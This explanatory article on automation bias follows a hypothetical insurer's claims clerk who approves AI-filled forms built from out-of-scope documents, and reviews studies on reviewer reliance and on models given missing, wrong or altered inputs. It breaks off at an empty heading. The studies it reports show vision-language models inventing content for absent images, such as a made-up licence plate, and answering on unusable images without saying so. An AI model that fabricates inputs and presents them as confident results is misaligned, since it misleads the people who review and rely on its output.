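# Automation bias when AI outputs look valid but the inputs fall outside the system's scope

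## Validated scope, format checks and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output and to neglect or discount contrary information. Psychologists described it in airline pilots in the 1990s, and the term now covers anyone who reviews a machine's output, from doctors reading a computer's diagnosis to office staff approving forms that software has filled in. The bias is especially hard to guard against when the machine receives a kind of input that nobody tested it on. Many AI systems process such an input without an error message and return an output that looks like any other, so the reviewer has no obvious reason to check it more closely.

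A hypothetical insurer uses a claims system that reads the documents policyholders, brokers and repair firms upload, then fills in a form with what the policy covers, the limit, the supplier and the amount due. A clerk looks over the form and approves it. Before launch, the insurer tested the system on several thousand typed policies and ordinary invoices, and it filled in 98% of the fields correctly.

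Two bad documents arrive one morning. The first is a household policy on which a broker has crossed out the clause covering burst pipes and added, in red, a requirement that the owner have the boiler inspected every year. The system returns "Burst pipes: covered, limit £10,000" and nothing about the boiler, because software that turns pages into text can lose pen strokes and colour, as researchers have measured. The second is a repair firm's estimate for a new ceiling, which the policyholder has uploaded as an invoice. It carries a supplier's name, a date and a total, so the system returns a supplier, a date and an amount due of £4,180, although nobody has repaired the ceiling yet. Both forms the system fills in look neat and complete.

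### Three questions about an input

Neither document tripped any alarm, because the upload page runs only a format check: an automatic test of a file's type, its size and whether the required fields are present, with no examination of what the fields mean. There are really three separate questions to ask about a document like this:

1. Is it well formed? The format check answers this.
2. Is its content of a kind the system supports? Answering that takes a semantic check, which looks at whether this is an invoice at all, or whether every printed clause is still in force.
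3. Does it resemble the data on which developers trained the system? Engineers call an input that differs statistically from the training data "out-of-distribution".

The answers can differ, as a few documents from the insurer's inbox show.

| Document | Well formed? | Content supported? | Resembles the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed invoice from a regular repair firm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
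| The same invoice in a file type the upload page rejects | No | Yes | Yes |
| Policy with the struck-out clause | Yes | No | Mostly; a pen stroke and a red note differ |
| Estimate uploaded as an invoice | Yes | No | Probably; it has an invoice's layout |
| Regular firm's invoice from a new scanner | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not; contrast and resolution have changed |

The estimate is a difficult case because a detector for statistically unusual inputs might not flag it. If the developers trained the system on a large set of business documents, that set probably included many estimates. The problem is the insurer's procedure, which treats any document submitted as an invoice as if it were a bill for finished work.

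A system's validated scope consists of the kinds of input, user and setting for which someone has tested its performance and its supplier claims that performance. An input outside that scope is out of scope even if the software accepts the file. Out-of-scope inputs overlap with inputs that differ statistically from the training data, but the two categories are not the same. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) describes an eye-disease system that worked well on scans from one machine and poorly on scans from another, until its developers added a step to normalise the images. A clinician would have considered both kinds of scan good pictures of an eye. The article also mentions a sepsis-warning system that was trained on intensive-care data but still passed a test in a community hospital. A statistical difference therefore does not settle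 whether a system will fail. The sepsis case also shows that validated scope depends on testing as well as on software, because the community hospital came within the scope when someone tested the system there.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration approves medical devices for specific uses, and using one outside that scope is called "off-label" use. Baroudi, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, a review of software that outlines organs and plans radiation doses, list off-label use and automation bias as separate things a clinic should consider before adopting such a tool. In the insurer's office, something like off-label use occurs together with automation bias. But off-label status depends on a regulator's decision, and a doctor who departs from an approved use will often know it, whereas the clerk doesn't know that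 the policy on the screen is outside the system's scope.

### From the cockpit to the claims desk

By the 1990s, flight computers were calculating fuel-efficient routes and diagnosing faults, which crews had once done themselves. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots in "glass cockpits", where computer displays replace dials. They described the errors that result from using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A pilot who takes this mental shortcut, or heuristic, reads the computer's message instead of the instruments.

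The researchers divided the resulting errors into two kinds. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, either without checking it or despite contrary information. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The clerk who approves "Burst pipes: covered" makes both errors with a single click, by acting on a wrong output and by overlooking the boiler requirement, which no field mentions.

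But people miss things without computers too, so early researchers had to show that the aid itself made a difference. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simplified flight simulation, keeping a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters had told this group that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map never would.

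Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although accurate readings were on the same screen. Across all 100 events, however, they still gave more correct responses than the unaided group, about 89 against 84. An organisation that looked only at the total would see that the aid helped on average, but would not see these errors.

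It is unclear how far this carries over to the clerk. The participants were students with a few minutes of practice, and each gauge event lasted only ten seconds, whereas a clerk can usually take longer. But the students had the contrary evidence in front of them, while the clerk's is in the uploaded document, which the clerk may never open. The experiment also did not include unsupported inputs, since the aid failed on ordinary events.

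Automation complacency, a related problem, is poor monitoring of an automated system, usually one that has worked well. According to Challen and colleagues, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has been generally reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) also found complacency where manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Researchers had usually studied complacency and automation bias separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey proposed one model to explain both.

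Alberdi et al. (2009) listed competing terms for the problem, including "over-reliance", "automation dependence" and computer-induced "confirmation bias", and argued that complacency often only seems the natural explanation. The errors may instead come from the ordinary ways people decide under uncertainty, with each decision depending on the case, the operator's skill and the design of the computer aid. The explanation affects the choice of remedy. An insurer that thinks its clerks are careless will supervise them more closely. But if the screen gives clerks no reason for doubt and checking takes time, approval can be a defensible choice, and closer supervision may leave the cause of the errors in place.

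### Trust and reliance

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, distinguish trust from reliance. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, what a person does with the output. People often confuse the two when they say that the cure for automation bias is to trust machines less. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, because workload, time pressure and self-confidence also affect what people do. A clerk with 200 forms to clear by five o'clock may distrust the system and approve its output anyway.

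Skitka calculated that the aid in the experiment was 94% reliable in announcing events and 94% reliable in its instructions, and therefore 88% reliable across all events. The students who used it guessed, on average, about 81% for the announcements and 82% for the instructions. They underrated the aid but still followed most of its wrong instructions. These averages don't show what any one student was thinking when pressing the button, but they make it doubtful that lowering people's opinion of a system is enough to stop them from following its wrong instructions.

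Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used "misuse" for overreliance on automation and "disuse" for its neglect. Lee and See describe misuse as people inadvertently violating critical assumptions and so relying on automation inappropriately, which closely fits the case of an out-of-scope input. The claims system works on the assumption that every clause printed in a policy is in force. The broker's handwritten change violated that assumption, and the clerk could not have learned this from the form.

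Lee and See also distinguish calibration, the match between a person's trust and the system's real capability, from resolution, which is how finely that trust follows differences in capability. A clerk who expects 98% of fields to be right is well calibrated for ordinary invoices. If the same clerk expects 98% on a policy covered in pen marks, resolution is poor, because the system's capability has dropped but the clerk's trust has not. Warning the clerk about AI in general might lower trust across the board, which would slow work on ordinary invoices and still not single out the marked-up policy.

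### The spread to AI systems

The concept moved from aviation into medicine, where the "instruction" became a suggested diagnosis. Baroudi and colleagues cite a study of a computerised diagnostic system in which, in 6% of cases, clinicians dropped their own correct decision and followed the computer's erroneous advice. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) includes an example from office systems, the British Post Office, where faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches. The software did not use AI, but people accepted its figures despite substantial evidence against them, and believed instead the unlikely idea that hundreds of postmasters were thieves.

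Legislators have since taken up the term. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to "remain aware" of the possible tendency to over-rely on the output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) calls this a vague recognition of human fallibility, and awareness is a modest requirement. The Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. Large companies also name the problem in their policies. *Unmitigated?* (2026) quotes Salesforce, the business-software firm, warning that users who trust AI outputs without critical analysis risk amplifying errors.

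The reviewer can also be a language model. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) examines whether language models that look for security flaws in code rely too heavily on the assurances of a conventional code-scanning tool. The model's task differs from the clerk's, but both check work on the basis of a clean-looking result from another source.

### Why an out-of-scope input differs from an ordinary mistake

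The claims system also makes mistakes on documents it supports, such as reading a 7 as a 1 or taking the date of the visit for the date of the invoice. The insurer's tests counted these errors, and the 98% accuracy figure reflects them. The figure does not apply to the struck-out policy, because the test set contained nothing like it. Accuracy on such documents might be 90% or close to zero.

Some invented numbers show how easily this disappears from view. Suppose that 3% of incoming fields come from out-of-scope documents and that the system gets only 20% of those right. Overall accuracy is then

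0.97 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.20 ≈ 0.957

or just under 96%. A manager watching the monthly average would see a dip of about two percentage points. Yet out-of-scope documents would account for 2.4 of the 4.3 wrong fields in every hundred, more than half of all errors from 3% of the material.

An output's format may not reveal that the input was out of scope. Challen and colleagues describe a hypothetical clinical case, based on known weaknesses, in which a usually reliable system receives an input unlike its training data and confidently predicts a low risk of malignancy, and a busy clinician then stops considering alternatives. They also point out that some algorithms give no estimate of confidence. Where there is an estimate, it may measure the wrong thing. A score for how clearly the system has read the words "burst pipes" could be very high on the struck-out policy, since a thin line through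 the words leaves them legible.

The clerk's sense of difficulty is not much help either. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of leading general-purpose systems as "jagged" because they could answer expert-level science questions and still struggle to count the objects in an image. A newer model might well detect the broker's pen stroke, but the insurer would have to test it on marked-up policies to find out, and only that test would bring those policies inside the validated scope.

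Challen and colleagues recommend abstention, meaning that a system refuses to make a prediction when it detects an unfamiliar input. A milder measure is a scope warning, which tells the reviewer that the input may lie outside what the system supports. Both measures require something to detect the problem first, which the format check cannot do. To test whether the clerks would catch the resulting errors unaided, the insurer could slip a marked-up policy into an ordinary day's work as a seeded input, which is a planted document with a known defect.

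Out-of-scope inputs can be accidental, as when a policyholder picks the wrong menu item or a broker amends a policy by hand, as brokers have always done. They can also be deliberate. A repair firm that wants its money early might learn that the system accepts estimates as invoices, and a claimant might notice that it pays out on clauses that have been crossed out by hand. The clerk sees the same tidy form in either case. Past records help the insurer predict accidents, which tend to recur at a roughly steady rate. They are less useful for predicting deliberate misuse, because someone who has found a gap can keep using it and tell others.

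## Why accepting a plausible output can seem reasonable

A clerk who approves the form for the struck-out policy is wrong about the burst pipes, but not checking the form may still have been a sensible decision. Checking takes time, most forms are right, and this one looks like the others. Whether this reasoning is sound depends on a few quantities the insurer could estimate.

### When a check pays for itself

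A reviewer should check an output when

p × L > C

where p is the probability that the output is wrong, L is what an undetected error costs and C is what a check costs. This version assumes that a check catches every error. If checks caught only 70% of errors, the left-hand side would shrink by the same proportion and fewer checks would be worth making.

Take another set of invented figures, this time counting whole documents instead of fields. The insurer receives 1,000 documents, of which 30 are out of scope. The system makes an error on 2% of the documents it supports and on 60% of those it doesn't. A check costs 1, which might stand for five minutes of the clerk's time, and an error costs 20. The expected number of errors is

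970 × 0.02 + 30 × 0.60 = 19.4 + 18 = 37.4

so the 30 out-of-scope documents cause 18 of about 37 errors. For a document picked at random, p is 3.74%, and accepting it unchecked costs the insurer 0.0374 × 20, or about 0.75, on average. That is less than the cost of a check. A clerk who cannot tell the two groups apart therefore does best to accept everything, including the policy with the crossed-out clause. But for a document that the clerk knows to be out of scope, the expected loss is 0.60 × 20 = 12, and a check is well worth making.

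| What the clerk does | Cost of checks | Cost of missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 748 | 748 |
| Checks a random half | 500 | 374 | 874 |
| Checks everything | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Checks only the 30 out-of-scope documents | 30 | 388 | 418 |

Checking a random half of the forms costs more than checking none, though it may look like a prudent compromise. If a manager reacted to the burst-pipe mistake by telling clerks to check more forms without saying which, each extra check would lose about 0.25. Knowing which documents are out of scope saves 330 per thousand, so the insurer should pay at most that much for a perfect way of identifying them, and less for an imperfect one.

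The case for accepting everything is fairly fragile, because it fails if out-of-scope documents rise from 3% to a little over 5% of the total, or if an error costs 27 instead of 20. Deliberate misuse could easily cause that rise in out-of-scope documents, and nothing on the clerk's screen would show that the case no longer held.

The sums also treat the insurer and the clerk as one person, but the clerk spends the five minutes while the insurer or the policyholder bears most of the loss. If the clerk bears only a twentieth of the loss from an error, perhaps as a mild complaint from a supervisor months later, then the clerk's expected loss is 0.60 × 1 = 0.6, even for a document known to be out of scope. That is less than the cost of a check, so a clerk who considers only their own losses would approve the form while knowing that the system doesn't support the document.

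### Do reviewers weigh costs like this?

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested a cost-benefit account of this kind by asking participants recruited online which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed route highlighted, and this route ran through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The researchers measured overreliance as the percentage of wrong suggestions that participants accepted.

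The researchers varied the effort of checking by changing the size of the maze. Among people who saw only the suggestion, overreliance was higher on 25×25 mazes than on 10×10 ones. The highlighted line made no detectable difference at either size, but it reduced overreliance on 50×50 mazes, which take the most work to solve unaided. In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the line with written directions ("left, left, up, right"), which participants had to trace square by square. Overreliance was higher than with the line and about the same as with no explanation.

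In a further experiment, 114 people worked on the largest mazes for a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions at the higher rate. The cost model predicts a difference in that direction, because when the AI is wrong on roughly one maze in five, a check is worth about a fifth of a cent at the lower rate and ten cents at the higher.

The researchers had expected the highlighted line to help on the medium mazes too, but it didn't. The results also show only that people respond to the effort and rewards involved in checking, not that they check the right number of outputs. A participant could check more when the bonus rises and still check far too little.

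Participants had a better basis than the clerk for estimating how often the AI failed. They practised with it beforehand and learned immediately whether each answer was right, and all the mazes were of a kind that the AI supposedly handled. The clerk has to estimate p for a mixture of documents with much poorer feedback.

### A good record and how it misleads

Most of what the clerk knows about the system comes from forms it processed without trouble. Under the invented figures, a conscientious clerk who checks 20 random documents in the first week has a 54% chance of seeing no out-of-scope documents and a 47% chance of finding no errors. A clerk who found no errors would naturally relax.

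Complaints would not correct the impression, because many of these errors favour the person who could complain. A policyholder has no reason to telephone if the insurer pays for a burst pipe despite the crossed-out clause, and neither does a repair firm that is paid before starting work. If the clerk learns of only a quarter of the errors, the apparent error rate is about 0.9% and the apparent loss per unchecked form is about 0.19, instead of the true 0.75. So a clerk may apply the rule correctly but use a badly wrong value of p.

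*When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an opinion essay by Stein whose byline also credits three AI tools, uses the term "learned carelessness" for people's tendency to check less after consistent success. On this view, a more reliable system can make the remaining errors harder to catch. Under the cost model, a lower p does justify fewer checks, but only if p falls for the documents at hand. An update that halves the error rate on ordinary invoices gives the clerk good reason to trust the system more on invoices, but not on marked-up policies.

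An older aviation experiment, *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure*, tested how well people notice a failure that happens only once. In a flight simulation, one group tracked a target, managed fuel and watched engine status, while another group only watched engine status. People doing all three tasks were worse at spotting a single failure of the automation than at spotting engine malfunctions under manual control. More of them caught the failure in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten. Detection also declined over time in a simple task, so a heavy workload can't be the whole explanation.

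A clerk's shift lasts far longer than half an hour, although a clerk can pause, which a flight simulation doesn't allow. If the decline also occurs in clerical work, a clerk would be more likely to let the same marked-up policy through late in the afternoon than at nine in the morning. The cost model accounts for this only if tiredness makes checking take more effort.

### Attention, effort and a neat form

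In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey used attention to connect poor monitoring with the tendency to follow a machine's advice. People have limited attention, and it goes first to tasks that nobody else will do. A clerk who is also answering calls and writing to policyholders will give the automated forms whatever attention is left. On this account, the clerk may never consider checking a particular form, whereas the person in the cost model considers it and declines.

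Competition between tasks can't explain every case, because researchers have also found automation bias in people with only one task. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites work suggesting that the difficulty of verifying an output may contribute in such cases. To verify an output, the clerk has to open the upload, find the relevant clause and compare it with the form.

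*Alignment Debt* (2025), a study of the work people do to make AI usable, distinguishes whether people verify an output at all from how many sources they consult when they do. A clerk who opens the policy and sees the printed words "burst pipes" has verified the form, but may stop there and miss the red note about the boiler on the next page. According to the study, most research on verification concerns high-stakes fields such as medicine and law, and the accumulated effort of routine checks has received less attention. A claims office has many such checks, each of which seems to take little effort by itself.

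Putting the evidence closer to hand makes checking easier but doesn't guarantee that anyone examines it. *VArify* (2026), which presents a tool for verifying language models' answers about food science, cites a study in which even experts on knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts) could over-trust wrong answers that came with helpful-looking diagrams. Clerks might likewise over-trust a claims system that displayed a small picture of the policy beside each field, if they took the picture as a sign that the system had read the policy properly.

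Reviewers may also judge an answer by its form. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had people evaluate answers from several language models over three rounds. The evaluators often conflated criteria they were supposed to score separately, such as correctness, relevance and consistency with sources. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted well-formed wrong answers as credible. But the researchers changed both the tasks and the scoring method between rounds, so the study can't show that density alone caused the shift. The evaluators were also reading prose, where fluency is more noticeable than in a form with four fields.

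A neat layout can be a reasonable cue when a person has filled in the form. Someone who leaves boxes blank and writes sums in the margin may well have been careless elsewhere. In general, a feature of an output is evidence of an error only to the extent that it is more common among wrong outputs than among right ones. Bayes' rule states this exactly:

odds of error after seeing the feature = odds of error before × (how often wrong outputs have it ÷ how often right outputs have it)

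The claims system fills in the same template every time, so its forms are equally neat whether they are right or wrong. A neat layout therefore doesn't make an error any less likely. A clerk who feels reassured by it is relying on a habit that worked for paper forms, where neatness suggested that someone had taken care.

### Is this bias at all?

Given this arithmetic, the clerk may not be biased. If checking a form costs more than it saves on average, a clerk who accepts every form is doing what a careful economist would recommend, and the occasional bad policy is an expected result of following a good rule. Stein similarly calls it "not irrational" to leave AI outputs unchecked, because checking can easily take longer than generating the answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues also describe overreliance as a strategic choice that people can make differently when costs change, and reject the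 idea that it is inevitable.

Accepting a plausible output can be reasonable, so accepting a wrong answer is poor evidence of bias by itself. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate to consult. The experts did better overall with the AI, but the researchers still recorded an automation bias rate of about 7%, counting cases in which an expert had been right alone and then accepted wrong advice.

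Some of those reversals might happen to a perfectly sensible expert. Researchers measure how far advice moves people with a quantity called the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

An expert who first says 40%, sees the AI's 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. According to Rosbach and colleagues, a weight of about half is generally rational when the advice is well meant and independent of the first estimate. In their experiment, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's own. A person who averages two imperfect estimates will do better overall but will sometimes spoil a good first answer. A count of spoiled answers therefore can't distinguish this averaging from neglect.

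Time pressure made the experts rely on the AI more. It made the errors that resulted from reversals larger, but the reversals were no more frequent. The cost model would predict the heavier reliance, since checking is harder when time is short. Other studies that Rosbach and colleagues review found that people under time pressure relied less on automation, so the effect probably depends on the task.

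The clerk has even less protection than the pathologists. Unless the insurer asks for a judgement before showing the form, the clerk starts from the system's answer and has no earlier estimate to average with it.

The objection leaves out whether the reviewer had any contrary information to neglect. A clerk who sees only the completed form for the struck-out policy has no cue that this document differs from the rest. The pen stroke is in the uploaded file, but the clerk would have to check the file to see it, and has no reason to check this file over any other. The clerk then accepts the form because of how the insurer has arranged the work.

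A reviewer ignores a cue when it is already in front of them and they understand what it means, but they accept the output anyway. Suppose the screen shows the policy beside the form, with the red ink visible, and the clerk knows that the system can't read handwriting. The relevant p is now 60% and the expected loss is 12, so the average of 0.75 no longer justifies accepting the output. The students in Skitka's flight simulation were closer to this case, since they could see gauges they had reason to trust.

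The distinction depends on what the person understands. A clerk may notice the red ink and assume that the system took it into account, as a human colleague would have. The clerk doesn't know enough about the system's scope to recognize the ink as a warning, and looking harder at the page would not supply that knowledge.

A defender of rational reliance could reply that checking even a visible cue takes effort and attention, because Skitka's students had to look away from a moving target to read a gauge. That may be true, but if any neglected cue can be called too demanding to check, no experiment could count against the theory. Those demands have to be measured independently. Vasconcelos and colleagues made a start by adapting a method from research on mental effort to measure how much money an explanation was worth to 76 participants. Participants valued explanations more when the maze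 was harder and when the explanation was easier to follow.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* also assigns a cost to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, so that people's behaviour can be compared with the lowest-cost strategy. In data from earlier experiments, people's monitoring was more "expensive" by this measure when the automation was constant and highly reliable. This is some evidence against the view that people simply settle on the efficient amount of checking. However, the best strategy in this model is the same however reliable the automation is, whereas in the insurer's calculation a lower error rate justifies fewer checks. Whether behaviour is judged rational or biased therefore depends partly on which costs the researcher includes.

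### If the clerk knew the input was unsupported

The two accounts make different predictions about a clerk who learns, before approving the form, that the system doesn't support this document. On the cost account, the clerk's estimate of p rises from about 4% to 60%, so the clerk checks. If the clerk was also checking other documents, those checks should become rarer, because the expected loss on a document known to be in scope is only 0.40. The clerk should check more of the unsupported documents when errors have personal consequences and fewer when each check takes an hour.

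If automation bias is at work, telling clerks that a document is unsupported will help less than the sums imply. Some will read the message, look at the neat form and approve it anyway, even though checking is quick and they would bear the consequences of a mistake. On the attentional account, the result should also depend on workload. The same message might work well for a clerk with nothing else to do but fail for one who is on the telephone, even if the stakes are the same.

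In one small, exploratory part of the maze research, Vasconcelos and colleagues made the AI's errors as obvious as they could by turning the proposed route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the wrong suggestions. This supports the view that people accept wrong suggestions because checking takes effort, at least for people with a single task and an unmistakable cue, but the sample is too small to rule out a modest rate of acceptance. The blue line also identified a definite error. When a clerk is told that a document is unsupported, there is still a 40% chance that the form is right, and the clerk has to open the policy to find out.

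## What systems return for inputs they do not support

If the claims system left a field blank whenever a broker had marked up the policy, the clerk would have a reason to open the file. Researchers have tested whether AI systems give this kind of warning by feeding them altered, mismatched or missing inputs and recording the outputs, without a human reviewer. The systems usually returned a complete answer with no sign of a problem.

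### Policy files with coloured requirements

Three researchers at Amazon tested a problem close to the insurer's. A converter normally turns a Word document into text before a language model works on it. In *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) measured what this conversion loses. They first scanned 6,462 real policy documents from a public collection. About a third contained red text or highlighting, and 10.3% of the documents used it in a sentence that stated an obligation. The mainstream converters they tested kept the words of such sentences but usually dropped the colour.

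For the main experiment, the researchers chose documents with at least one marked requirement and at least three unmarked ones. This left 84 documents with 332 marked requirements and 4,192 unmarked ones, and the main comparison used 76 of these documents. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, several versions of each document from different converters, and each time asked it to list every requirement that the document's author had singled out for special attention. The answer key came from the formatting codes in the Word file, so nobody had to judge which requirements were important.

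The researchers scored each list for precision, the share of listed requirements that the author really had marked, and recall, the share of marked requirements that the list included. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A system can't get a high F1 by listing everything or by listing one safe item, because the first makes precision very low and the second does the same to recall. The recall figures below are calculated from precision and F1.

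| Text the model received | Precision | Recall | F1 | Unmarked requirements wrongly listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markings preserved and labelled (the researchers' converter) | 0.824 | 0.59 | 0.690 | 1.1% |
| Markings preserved (docx2python) | 0.797 | 0.46 | 0.586 | 1.0% |
| Colour dropped (Docling) | 0.196 | 0.12 | 0.150 | 4.3% |
| Plain text | 0.437 | 0.04 | 0.075 | 0.5% |

With Docling, a common converter, about four in five of the requirements the model listed were wrong. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model without the colour guesses and therefore lists too many requirements. That fits the Docling result but not the plain-text result, where the model found only about 4% of the marked requirements and wrongly listed fewer unmarked ones than it did with the colour preserved. Losing the colour can therefore produce a list of mostly wrong items or one with hardly any items, and a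 reader could take either for a finished answer.

The wording of the requirements only weakly indicated which ones were marked. A program trained on the correct answers scored 0.664 at telling marked from unmarked requirements, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A search for urgent words scored 0.508.

### Why the pipeline checks passed

No converter raised an error or reported missing content. According to Zhao and colleagues, a routine health check, a check of the output's structure and a check of the text's length would all have passed. These checks test format, which was correct. A check for missing words would not have helped much either. In a second experiment, the researchers ran the converted text through a complete system that summarised each document as a set of reference files. About 67% of the marked requirements' text survived with their own converter and 61% with Docling,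 but F1 was 0.503 with theirs and 0.084 with Docling. Most of the text survived in both cases, but Docling left no record of which parts the author had marked.

The researchers recommend checking inside the converter, while the original markings are still available. Their converter now verifies that every marking it finds belongs to a specific piece of text, and this check revealed a mistake in a table they had already published. They found another gap when an early version of the converter scored zero on questions about headers and footers in Microsoft's Office Comprehension Benchmark, a set of test questions about Office files. That version read only the body of the document. An insurer could easily have the same problem if its policies give the effective date in a header.

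### Which markings mattered

To find out which markings the model depended on, the researchers removed one kind at a time. Average F1 per document fell by 0.302 without highlighting and by 0.262 without colour. Removing bold, italics, typewriter-style fonts or strikethrough made no measurable difference. The researchers attribute this to authors using some of these markings too freely for them to mean much. One document had over a thousand passages in bold.

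That explanation doesn't work for strikethrough, which was rare. The answer key contained only requirements in red or highlighted text, so removing strikethrough could hardly have changed the score. The experiment didn't test whether the system could tell which clauses were still in force, so it doesn't show that an insurer can safely ignore whether a clause is crossed out.

Only 35 of the 6,462 documents contained manual strikethrough. If the insurer tested its system on 3,000 documents from a similar collection, it would expect about 16 to contain strikethrough. The system could fail on every one of them and lose only about half a percentage point of accuracy.

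Forty documents contained tracked changes, which Word uses to record edits. Word stores inserted and deleted passages one level deeper in the file than ordinary text, so a converter that reads only the ordinary level skips both the deleted text and the new wording in force. Of the 28 recorded edits the researchers examined, plain-text conversion lost the value completely in 16 and kept only the old value in three. If a broker had used tracked changes to cut a limit from £10,000 to £5,000, keeping only the old value would give the clerk a form showing £10,000.

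The researchers' converter kept both values and marked the old one as superseded in 27 of the 28 edits. None of the other converters marked the old value in any edit. But when a model was asked to choose the current value, it did about as well with docx2python's output (83%) as with the researchers' converter's (82%), on about 35 answers. Docx2python discards deleted text, so it often happens to leave only the right value. The researchers base no claim on this test because it was so small.

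### What preserving the colour repaired

The improvement was large and didn't depend on the researchers' own converter, since docx2python also reached an F1 of 0.586. Labelling a red passage as a critical warning, instead of only recording that it was red, added another 0.085 to the average F1 per document. This gain was only just statistically significant and held in three of the six models tested. Recovering the markings required no extra calls to a language model, although the converted documents were about twice as long as plain text.

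Even so, Claude Opus 4.6 missed about 40% of the marked requirements. Two newer models did worse with the same colour information. Claude Opus 5 had an F1 of 0.358. Claude Sonnet 5 had an F1 of 0.164 because it listed few requirements. Of those it listed, 96% were right, but it found only 9% of the marked ones. The insurer would therefore have to test the converter and the model together, and test them again whenever it changed either.

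The household policy is also harder than these files because a broker who crosses out a clause with a pen leaves none of the Word formatting codes that the researchers' converter reads. The system would have to find the stroke in a scanned image of the page, which this converter doesn't attempt.

### Answers about pages that aren't there

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, can in principle read a scan directly. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions that each referred to an image, in 20 categories from chest X-rays to licence plates, and sent them to such models without the images. They called a response a mirage if it described the missing image without expressing doubt. In a mirage, the model makes up the input itself, rather than adding a false detail to a real input as in an ordinary hallucination.

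The models all dated from 2025 and included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompt also included an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models reached 90–100%. A language model scored the responses and counted as a mirage any that neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty. The figures may therefore include a few responses that avoided the question for some other reason.

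Some of the questions resembled the insurer's work. When asked to transcribe a handwritten note, Gemini 3 Pro returned a reminder to check the expiration date on the milk, and a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro returned an emotional apology. Gemini 3 Pro also gave a Texas licence plate number, "BYR 3342". A claims system built on such a model could invent a broker's note if the scan failed to upload. However, these were single questions to general-purpose models, not tests of form-filling software.

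The consumer versions of these models acknowledged missing images more often than the versions that companies connect to their own software. But adding a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" brought the mirages back. Business software often adds a line like this automatically, and the line would still be there if the attachment failed to load.

Asadi and colleagues also found that missing images can go unnoticed in accuracy tests. Four leading models kept on average 70–80% of their scores on six standard tests after the researchers removed the images. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays. By learning patterns in the questions and answers, it outperformed the leading vision-language models on unseen questions from the same collection and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

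This casts some doubt on the insurer's 98%. Suppose nine in ten of its household policies cover burst pipes up to £10,000. A system that ignored the page and always gave that answer would be right 90% of the time. The insurer could check for this by rerunning its accuracy test with blank pages. It should not tell the system that the pages are blank, because the test would then underestimate how well the system can do without reading anything. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its scores fell in most categories.

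A model can also answer without using an image that is present. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that an answer alone can't show whether the model used the image. Its method compares a model's answers with and without the image, then looks in the model's internal activity for signs that it relied on something else.

### Wrong pages

A misfiled document is probably more common in an office than a blank one. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, took questions from ten collections, including one about documents and one about infographics, and paired each question with four images:

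- the correct image
- a different image from the same collection
- an image from another collection
- a black rectangle

The researchers tested 14 models on the resulting 19,004 pairs. They reported how often each model answered when it should have refused, as a share of all pairs. Since a quarter of the pairs were valid, a model that never refused would score 75%. Multiplying the reported scores by 4/3 gives the share of unusable images that each model answered. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest share, at 76%. GPT-5.4 answered 97% of the unusable images, and several weaker models answered all of them.

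Much of this disappeared when the researchers asked each model to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank while answering. Claude Opus 4.8 then accepted 15% of the unusable images and GPT-5.4 accepted 24%. Weaker models benefited less, and BLIP-2 still accepted everything. Phi-3.5-Vision accepted only 12%, but mainly because it rejected almost every image, including the correct ones, which would make it useless in practice.

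### Spotting the odd one out

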